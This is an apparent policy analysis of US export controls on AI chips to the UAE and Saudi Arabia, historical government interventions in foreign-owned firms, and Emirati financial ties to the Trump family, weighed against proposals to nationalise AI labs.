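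In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of AI chips worldwide. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The rule exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier.

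The basic cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will provide about five times that much compute. Companies that met strict security standards could get larger allowances. An American cloud company with the highest status could put up to 7 per cent of its AI computing in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in all countries outside the allied tier combined. Such a company with 10 gigawatts worldwide could build 700 megawatts in the UAE.

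These percentages addressed Aschenbrenner's concern about how much American compute a Gulf host could seize. A company with 7 per cent of its compute in the UAE would keep 93 per cent after a seizure, a ratio of more than 13 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in his example. The government would have set this limit without owning any of the companies.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to BABL AI's *Commerce Department Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Tightens Global Chip Export Controls*. That month Washington agreed an AI partnership with the UAE, which Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says would give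 G42 far more computing power than the rule's caps had allowed.

### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Nvidia fits 72 of these chips in a rack that draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. One company's full allocation would use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

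Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that G42 and HUMAIN had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them. When the Commerce Department announced the approvals, it said it was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements. Outsiders therefore knew the maximum number of chips but could not judge the safeguards. They could not tell, for example, whether HUMAIN had to admit American inspectors or only submit reports.

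### What changed for the UAE in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries that gets its most favourable treatment. Press reports gave the impression that licensing had ended. In fact, most of the exemptions apply only to recipients that BIS has approved by name, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out. The text of the rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets out who qualifies:

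| Recipient | AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No end date |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it |
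| Other companies in the UAE, including Anthropic | No | May ask to join the list |
| HUMAIN and other Saudi buyers | No | The rule covers only the UAE |

Less than three years after the near-ban, the Emirati armed forces could get advanced AI chips without a licence. The exporter must still confirm that BIS has approved the recipient and every end user, and must keep checking for sanctions and forbidden uses, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

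A company asks BIS to add it to the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the departments of Defense and Energy, which take part in ordinary licensing. This may speed up decisions, but it also means fewer officials can object.

G42 and Core42 are supposed to become American companies by April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The US government is using export controls to push an Emirati company towards American ownership, and it has done so without any lab changing owners. Critics of MGX's shares in the labs fear influence in the opposite direction.

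The Commerce Department also linked the chips to investment in the United States. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE had already made that promise in May 2025, so the reaffirmation is weak evidence that Washington got anything new for the July concession. The rule sets no sum or deadline, and it does not say that a recipient loses its status if the money does not arrive, so the link looks like a political bargain that either government could interpret as it liked.

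Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision on MGX and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The objection was about more than chips, because MGX had earlier used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment.

### Why repeated licences give leverage

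A Gulf company that plans to grow needs repeated approvals to buy more chips. HUMAIN wants 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. At about 70 megawatts for each 35,000 chips, it would need more than two dozen approvals the size of its first, though that number will change with newer chips. Before each approval, officials could inspect the existing sites, compare HUMAIN's reports with what they found, and refuse if it had broken its terms. HUMAIN also needs spare parts and software updates for the chips it already has.

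Export licensing is a serious answer to the claim that only state control can make foreign ties safe. HUMAIN has strong reasons to obey a regulator that can stop its growth, and the regulator can do that without owning shares in xAI. Chavez also thinks the Gulf partnerships need sustained American leverage, or they could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

The July rule weakened that leverage over the UAE. Officials can no longer stop a shipment to an approved company by delaying a licence. They have to take the company off the list, which might upset a friendly government. G42's April 2027 deadline is the main exception. BIS expected the rule to cut licence applications by only about 50 a year, so it saved officials little paperwork compared with the leverage they gave up.

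The exemption now lets OpenAI receive chips for Stargate UAE without a licence, so officials also can't set licence conditions. OpenAI's entry on the list doesn't specify who must guard the building or which models may run there. The diffusion rule would have put some model weights under export control too, but BIS formally removed that control in November 2026. The government would need another power, such as the one it used against Anthropic in June, to keep a particular model out of Abu Dhabi.

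### Chips that have already arrived

If relations with a Gulf government broke down, BIS could suspend undelivered orders, but it could not use an export licence to recover chips already delivered, and the host could go on using them.

BIS ran into this limit in 2026 with Chinese companies that have data centres outside China. A rule from November 2023 already required a licence for chips going to such companies, but when the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether the administration still enforced that requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. By then exporters had had a year to ship chips. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not make data centres stop using the chips or stop anyone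 from servicing them.

Chips should go to the Gulf in batches, because a company that has received only a tenth of its planned chips has much more to lose by breaking the rules than one that has them all and doesn't yet need the next generation. Each batch should also be small enough that officials could tolerate losing it. Unlike an open-ended exemption, approvals of 35,000 chips fit this approach reasonably well if BIS checks each batch before releasing the next.

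### Renting chips from a distance

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting them in someone else's data centre. BIS had long advised that this kind of remote use was not an export. The diffusion rule was meant to close part of this gap, and dropping the rule appeared to reopen it, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

BIS closed much of this gap again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres worldwide.

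"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, about as much as 760 H100s, at one site or across sites that work as a single system. That is less than 1 per cent of the compute in one of the November 2025 approvals, if a GB300 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. A Gulf cloud company could therefore need a licence because of one fairly small Chinese customer. BIS's July exemption for G42 doesn't override controls on end use, so the new rule should apply to G42 too.

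A Chinese company could still get around the limit by renting just under it from several unconnected data centres, or by using a front company that hides its ownership. The exporter's duty also depends on what it knows. BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a careless operator may not check thoroughly.

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This threat should influence a cloud company that wants to expand, but not one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about whether past arrangements were legal could be challenged.

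### Smuggling and inspections

Smuggling networks have undermined the chip controls and been very hard for Washington to combat, according to the American Security Project, a think tank. The best-known recent case is that of Megaspeed, which reportedly agreed $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher than normal risk of diversion.

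The UAE is a trading hub, and BIS admits that smugglers could exploit its transport links. BIS has an export control officer there and works with the Emirati authorities. Inspecting a large AI site is manageable, since 35,000 GB300s fit in about 490 racks and an inspector can check their serial numbers, but counting the racks won't show who is renting them. Traders who move small consignments through free ports are harder to track.

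The UAE exemption makes smuggling harder to prevent, because the Bureau of Industry and Security no longer reviews each sale in advance. Exporters still have to keep records, so investigators can trace a shipment afterwards, but by then the chips may be gone. A government takeover of the labs would do little to solve this problem, since smugglers get their chips from suppliers and resellers.

### Location checks and the bills in Congress

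Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help prove where the chip is. The server sends a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key. The delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Abu Dhabi gets an answer over fibre 2 milliseconds after sending the question, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. An answer from a chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

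Remote location checks would help against smuggling, though someone might extract the key a chip uses to identify itself, and a chip that is switched off can't respond. The checks would not stop a foreign user from renting a chip in an approved building, or a host government from seizing the building.

Several bills would tighten the controls or make them harder for a president to change:

- The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips and make exporters report signs of diversion.
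- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would put remote use clearly within export law.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales.
- The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern. The Senate put it in its defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

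BIS still relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when it issued its remote-use rule in November 2026. Of the four bills, the Chip Security Act would have the most effect in the Gulf, because it also covers exports to friendly countries. None of the bills would restore a limit on what share of its compute an American company may put in the UAE.

### A policy that changed in four months

The United States announced strict caps on AI chip exports to the Gulf in January 2025 and abandoned them in May. Critics can fairly say that export controls this easy to reverse depend on who is president. A data centre may run for twelve years, spanning three or four presidential terms, and one lenient administration can approve exports of chips that a stricter successor cannot recall. The reversal also left it unclear for a year which requirements still applied to Chinese companies abroad.

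Defenders of the change see it as an ordinary democratic choice, since voters had elected a new president and the old administration had issued the rule in its last week. The new administration thought the caps would harm American companies and push friendly countries towards China. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, describes the new approach as a bet that sales to the Gulf would bring enough revenue and innovation to outweigh the greater risk of leaks, and says it is unclear which approach is right.

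Both arguments have merit, because a policy can be legitimate and still be unreliable. If Congress wanted the limits to outlast a change of president, it could write a cap into law and require site inspections before each new delivery. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only by a public vote.

The same objection applies to state ownership of the labs. The president who dropped the caps would also have appointed the people running a state-owned OpenAI, and they could have agreed to build in Abu Dhabi. BIS had to publish its July rule, so Senator Warren could object to the sentence about MGX, whereas a state-owned lab might make a similar decision in private.

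## When governments have taken over firms because of foreign ties

American Marconi, General Aniline and Film, Nexperia, TikTok and British Steel all had foreign owners that a government came to distrust. Only General Aniline and British Steel ended up in state ownership. The United States was at war when it seized General Aniline, and British Steel's owner was planning to shut the company's furnaces. In the other cases the government changed the owner or tried to limit what the owner could do, but left the company in private hands.

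### American Marconi and RCA

The British Marconi Company set up American Marconi in 1899 to use Guglielmo Marconi's radio patents in the United States. In 1912 the subsidiary took over a bankrupt competitor's stations and came to dominate American radio. Radio was the only way to reach a ship at sea, and it could also carry messages across the Atlantic without undersea cables, many of which British firms owned.

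When the United States entered the First World War, the Navy took control of the country's radio stations, whether their owners were British or American, so foreign ownership was not the main reason for the takeover. It later became a reason to keep control of the stations. Josephus Daniels, the Navy Secretary, asked Congress to make radio a permanent state monopoly, but a House committee shelved the bill in early 1919.

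That spring, General Electric (GE) was close to selling British Marconi a set of powerful transmitters, then the best equipment for sending messages overseas, along with exclusive rights to use them. Naval officers asked GE to call off the sale. The Marconi companies were GE's only large customer for the equipment, so the officers and GE's Owen Young planned to create an American customer.

General Electric bought the British parent's stake in American Marconi and moved the business into a new private company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), before the end of 1919. The British company agreed under pressure, because the US government still held American Marconi's stations and was reluctant to return them to a firm under British influence. RCA's rules allowed only American citizens on its board, limited foreigners to voting 20 per cent of the stock, and let a government representative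 attend board meetings.

The RCA case is probably the closest precedent for the AI labs, because Britain was a friendly country and the US Navy was worried about a foreign customer as well as a foreign owner. A ban on Gulf money would leave the labs looking for other investors, much as GE needed another buyer after it lost its sale, and the government helped GE arrange a private one. But RCA became so dominant that the government brought an antitrust case, and GE had to give up its stake in 1932.

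### General Aniline and Film

The German chemical group IG Farben put its American businesses into a Delaware holding company in 1929. These businesses included dye works, the Agfa-Ansco film company and a share of Winthrop, a drug maker. The holding company, which later became General Aniline and Film, publicly denied that it had a parent. On paper, a Swiss company owned most of it, and that company said it had cut its links with IG Farben in 1940.

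American officials didn't believe this. They feared the company would pass research and commercial information to Germany, and managers loyal to IG Farben would hold back production of dyes and film that the armed forces needed. The government froze the company's foreign payments and removed suspect executives. In February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor, it also seized the foreign-held shares. The Office of Alien Property Custodian, which managed enemy property, then took over the company, and the government chose its directors.

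The government held the shares it had seized during the war for 23 years, mostly because of a lawsuit. It could have sold them to Americans, as it had with German property in the First World War, but the Swiss company went to court after the war to recover them, and the law did not allow a sale while the case continued. Congress changed the law in 1962, the two sides settled, and in 1965 the government sold its shares to the public for about $329 million.

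The General Aniline case is useful mainly as a warning about hidden ownership. The share register listed a Swiss firm, so officials could learn little from it about who was giving the orders. Gulf money can likewise reach American companies through other investors' funds. The case is a poor guide to what Washington should do about MGX, because the United States was at war with Germany and officials thought IG Farben controlled the whole company.

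The case also shows that a forced sale may not keep foreign owners out permanently. In 1918 the government had sold the German company Bayer's American business to an American firm, Sterling. Sterling set up Winthrop to sell some of Bayer's drugs and within a few years let the Germans buy half of Winthrop. A limit on foreign shareholding, like the one at RCA, would have prevented that.

### Nexperia

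Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before.

The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff. In effect, the order gave the minister a very broad golden share without any ownership of the company.

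The government accused Zhang of improperly moving money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. It feared that Europe could lose Nexperia's chips in an emergency. DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) also reported concern that intellectual property would go to China.

A court intervened at about the same time. Members of Nexperia's board had gone to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes over how companies are run. In October the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal stresses that a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost most of its votes only temporarily. The court adds that the minister's order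 played no part in its decision.

China responded by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, which threatened carmakers' supplies. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension a constructive step after China began allowing chip exports again. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

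The dispute had become much worse by late 2026:

- Nexperia split in practice. Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while the court's appointees run the rest and are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.
- A court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia, as Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* reports.
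- Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).
- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and to let the appointees sound out investors for a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) gives the fines as €5 million per violation or per day for most of the obligations, with a limit of €100 million on each and €300 million in total.

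At €5 million a day, a party would reach the limit for one obligation in 20 days. Wingtech might decide that control of Nexperia is worth more than the limit.

Wingtech says the appointees proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and let outside investors take control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The appointees deny trying to expropriate anyone and say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). In a separate appeal, an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court has recommended that the court uphold five of the Enterprise Chamber's earlier rulings (Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*).

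The Dutch state kept its direct power for less than two months, but 14 months after the first order it is still unclear who will own Nexperia. Supporters of narrow remedies can point out that a court removed the chief executive and took away his company's votes without nationalising anything. Opponents can reply that this did not secure the factories in China, although state ownership wouldn't have either.

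The Netherlands was also under pressure from Washington. The US had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and a new American rule was about to extend the restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own. The Dutch government said it had been seeking an exemption for Nexperia. The appointees now argue that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia at serious risk because of export controls in several countries. It is hard to tell how far the intervention was motivated by Zhang's conduct and how far by a wish to keep Nexperia on good terms with the United States.

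### TikTok

American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, hand over Americans' data or change which videos American users saw. ByteDance offered to store the data in the United States under the supervision of Oracle, an American software company, but officials thought this was not enough. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed the ban while negotiating a sale.

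TikTok signed the deal for a new American joint venture in December 2025 (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025) and completed it the next month.

| Owner | Share of the US venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Others, mostly linked to existing ByteDance investors | 35.1% |

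ByteDance's share of the TikTok venture is just below 20 per cent, the level at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. ByteDance also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is supposed to retrain it on American data while Oracle checks the result. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argues that the deal made the main complaints about TikTok worse, and notes that the Chinese government approved it.

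MGX's part in the deal is the most relevant to AI labs. The US government accepted an investor whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser in order to reduce a Chinese company's control over a service that Americans use every day. MGX got a board seat and a far larger percentage stake than any Gulf fund is known to hold in a frontier lab.

This suggests that Washington considered Emirati money acceptable in a sensitive company. Officials may have been wrong, and critics can point to MGX's other dealings with a company affiliated with the Trump family. But it would be awkward for the same government to argue that a smaller MGX stake in OpenAI, with no known board seat, is a reason to take over the company.

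The deal also shows how slow a forced sale can be. President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020, more than five years before the deal was done, and ByteDance kept running the app in the meantime. If Aschenbrenner is right about how quickly AI will advance, a remedy that slow would be useless for an AI lab.

### Reactors and a steelworks

Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, but they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the commission to license a reactor if it knows or has reason to believe that a foreigner owns, controls or dominates the applicant. For decades the commission treated this as an almost complete ban on majority foreign ownership, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive*.

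The bar affected a plan by the French company EDF and an American partner to build new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. When the partner withdrew, EDF was the only applicant left, and the project was cancelled, as the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) recounts. The government could enforce the bar without taking over a company or waiting for it to do something dangerous.

Congress loosened the rule in 2024. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), owners from India and from 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can get a reactor licence. The commission must still find that the licence would not harm defence, security or public safety. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are not on the list, so the old bar still applies to their companies and sovereign funds. The change took effect in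 July 2026, the same week the Commerce Department loosened its chip controls on the UAE.

The existing Gulf stakes are too small to give control, so a similar licence for labs would do little about them unless Congress added limits on data centres and funding.

Advocates of state control can fairly point out that nuclear technology began as a government monopoly. The United States government built the industry itself and, because of the atomic bomb, kept reactors and their fuel in state hands under a 1946 law. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954. The government did not take the technology from private firms that had foreign investors.

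The British government has fully nationalised British Steel. The Chinese company Jingye bought the firm in 2020 and said in 2025 that it was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that make new steel from raw materials. The government passed an emergency law that let it run the plant while Jingye kept the shares. Kirka (2026) reports in *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* that the government took full ownership on 16 July 2026, and that an independent valuer will decide whether Jingye gets any compensation. *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership* (The News International, 2026) reports that Parliament had passed a nationalisation act that week.

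Britain risked losing its steelmaking capacity, and the danger would have been much the same if a British owner had wanted to close the furnaces. Chinese ownership made ministers more suspicious of the owner's motives, but the plant's losses mattered more. British Steel is therefore weak evidence that foreign ties lead to nationalisation. It is better evidence that government control without ownership can be hard to sustain, since ministers directed the plant for 15 months and then decided that the state had to own it.

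### How the labs compare

The labs differ from these companies in the size of the foreign stake, the relations between the two governments, and how easily someone else could replace the foreign investor.

| Company | Foreign party's position | Relations with its home state | Could a private owner replace it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Marconi | Parent company | Wartime ally | Yes | Sale to a private American company |
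| General Aniline | Control, according to US officials | Enemy in war | Yes, but a lawsuit blocked a sale | 23 years of state ownership |
| Nexperia | Sole owner | Trading partner and rival | Possibly | A ministerial veto, then court-appointed managers |
| TikTok in the US | Parent company | "Foreign adversary" in US law | Yes | Forced sale of control |
| British Steel | Owner | Trading partner and rival | No obvious buyer | State management, then state ownership |
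| The labs' Gulf investors | Small minority stakes | Partner | Yes, for most stakes | Nothing public so far |

In all five earlier cases the foreign party owned or dominated the company. None of the governments nationalised a company because a foreign fund held a few per cent of it. RCA's rules allowed foreigners to keep up to a fifth of the votes, and the TikTok law let ByteDance keep almost as much.

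A foreign owner can be forced out even when its home country is friendly. The US Navy wanted British Marconi out even though Britain had just fought a war on the same side as the United States. But the Navy used pressure and a negotiated purchase, whereas the US government seized IG Farben's interests without paying for them at the time. If Washington came to distrust MGX, the American Marconi case suggests that it could buy out or exclude the fund without treating the UAE as an enemy.

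The availability of a private owner seems to explain the outcomes best. The US government found buyers for American Marconi and TikTok, so it did not need to own either. British Steel needed money that private investors were unlikely to provide. General Aniline fits only partly, because Americans would have bought it if the law had allowed a sale.

Foreign investors' shares in a lab should be fairly easy to sell, although the sums are large. A 1 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion at its November valuation, more than the first part of that month's funding round. A buyer might want a discount, and a sale could take months. Selling Anthropic shares should be simpler once the company is listed.

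If private investors stopped funding a lab, the government might have to choose between letting foreign investors take a much larger share, letting the lab fail, and paying to keep it running. The lab would then resemble British Steel more than RCA, and state ownership would be much easier to defend. Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising labs in roughly this situation, those that the markets reject, although they don't base their proposal on foreign ties.

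These cases are least useful for judging data centres abroad. Nexperia comes closest, because its Dutch managers lost control of factories in China, but the company owned those factories and its Chinese parent was already directing them. No government in the five cases had to decide what to do about a company's most valuable technology being kept in a building in a friendly country.

### How far to trust the pattern

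Five companies and one licensing rule are a small sample, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. The cases also span a century and three countries with different laws. A case from outside the set is a better test. Germany put Gazprom's German subsidiary under state trusteeship in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and nationalised it that November. The subsidiary had a hostile parent and needed billions of euros that private investors would not supply, so it fits the pattern well.

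The larger problem is that famous disputes are easier to find than deals that governments quietly accepted. GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for customers including the US military, may be a better guide to Gulf ownership than any of the cases above. An Abu Dhabi state investor created it with the American chip maker AMD in 2009, and Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign fund, later held a large majority of the shares. In 2015, after a CFIUS review, US officials let GlobalFoundries buy IBM's chip factories. Mubadala controlled this strategic technology company for years, and the US government neither nationalised it nor forced the fund to sell.

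## Whether state control would end the foreign ties

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic could end the lab's Gulf ties, but it might not want to. American officials helped arrange many of them, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, is also a business partner of the president's family.

### How Washington brokered the Gulf deals

American officials were bringing the labs and the Gulf together before Donald Trump returned to office. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that the Biden White House arranged meetings in June 2023 between Sheikh Tahnoon and senior executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. At about the same time, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, was helping OpenAI's Sam Altman navigate the Gulf's power brokers. Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024, partly because of these efforts. Biden's officials also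 kept tight limits on chip exports, so they seem to have been more comfortable with Gulf investment in American companies than with sending chips to the region.

The Trump administration wanted both foreign investment and overseas chip deals. In May 2025 Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE with a group of technology executives, and his administration dropped the Biden caps on chip exports the day he landed in Riyadh. The Saudis pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured 18,000 of Nvidia's best chips. The UAE got a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*.

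Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the Emirati agreement as a step towards American dominance in AI, with American companies running the data centres. Officials also wanted to keep the Gulf from turning to Chinese suppliers, and the UAE promised matching investment in American sites. These reasons for the deal would still apply if the government owned OpenAI, and the government would have a new one because it would share in the profits from Abu Dhabi.

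Officials who negotiated the Abu Dhabi campus are unlikely to pull OpenAI out of it just because they gain control of the company. A later administration might, but it could also order OpenAI to leave if the company were still private.

Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE. Nobody would have, but the project had foreign ties. It got most of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, and British scientists worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The government accepted these ties because it needed the ore and expertise, and owning the laboratory did not stop Fuchs from spying.

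### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family founded in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Weiss (2026) reports in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later and that World Liberty confirmed it to Fortune.

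The buyer agreed to pay half up front. About $187 million of that went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to press reports in FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). The two men who signed for the buyer held top positions at G42. Senate Banking Democrats say that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

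In a second deal, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, puts the money in safe assets and keeps the interest until someone cashes the token in. The investment went to Binance, though Phenomenal World describes the $2 billion as money for the Trump firm. World Liberty gained the interest on the dollars behind the tokens.

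Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. At a 4 per cent return, the reserves would earn $80 million a year in interest, and Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. The deal also made USD1 much bigger, since only about $127 million of it had existed before.

These dealings overlapped with American decisions about the UAE:

| Date | World Liberty and its Emirati partners | American policy |
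|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tahnoon's side agrees to buy 49% | The outgoing Biden administration issues its chip caps |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its investment in Binance | Trump receives Tahnoon at the White House |
| May 2025 | World Liberty says MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | Two weeks later, Trump's officials drop the caps and agree the Emirati chip plan |
| Summer 2026 | Tahnoon and co-investors reportedly hold 49% of the parent of World Liberty's planned bank | Commerce loosens chip rules for the UAE; a banking regulator gives the bank preliminary approval |

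The last stake comes from The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026), which cites the Journal.

### Timing and proof

World Liberty says that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in selling the 49 per cent stake, and that any claim linking it to the chip decisions is "100% false". It also objects that it is being held to a standard no other private company has to meet. The White House says there is no conflict of interest because the president's children manage his assets in a trust. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) points out that a blind trust typically has an independent trustee. Binance's chief executive says that MGX chose to pay in USD1 and that Binance gave the coin no special treatment.

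No public document or witness shows that the Emiratis paid for a chip decision. The timing looks bad, but there are other explanations. Trump's officials dropped the Biden caps for about 120 countries, not just the UAE, because they thought the caps would hurt American companies. When they licensed chips for G42 in November 2025, they approved the same number for Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, although the World Liberty deals involved Abu Dhabi and not Riyadh. But only the UAE got the much looser rules of July 2026, which its part in the war with Iran may explain.

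Senate Banking Democrats list ten American decisions that benefited the UAE. Several are weak evidence of a bargain. One is the start of a faster CFIUS process that investors from many countries could use, and another is MGX's 15 per cent of TikTok's American business, the same share that two American companies each received. The list also leaves out anything the UAE asked for and didn't get.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision about chips without the money, but that outsiders cannot know. He added that many people inside the government had opposed the decision. Weissman seems right that outsiders cannot know, and that is a good reason to keep officials from doing business with foreign governments.

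The argument about state control doesn't depend much on whether anyone can prove a bargain. Amodei worried that a lab hoping for Gulf money would find it harder to refuse a Gulf request. The same reasoning applies to a president whose family has an Emirati partner, especially if half of a $500 million purchase price was still unpaid when he took office. Tahnoon's side bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, a far larger share than any Gulf fund is known to own in a lab. If MGX's small stake in OpenAI makes the company untrustworthy, the World Liberty stake is at least as worrying, and state control would give the president more power over OpenAI.

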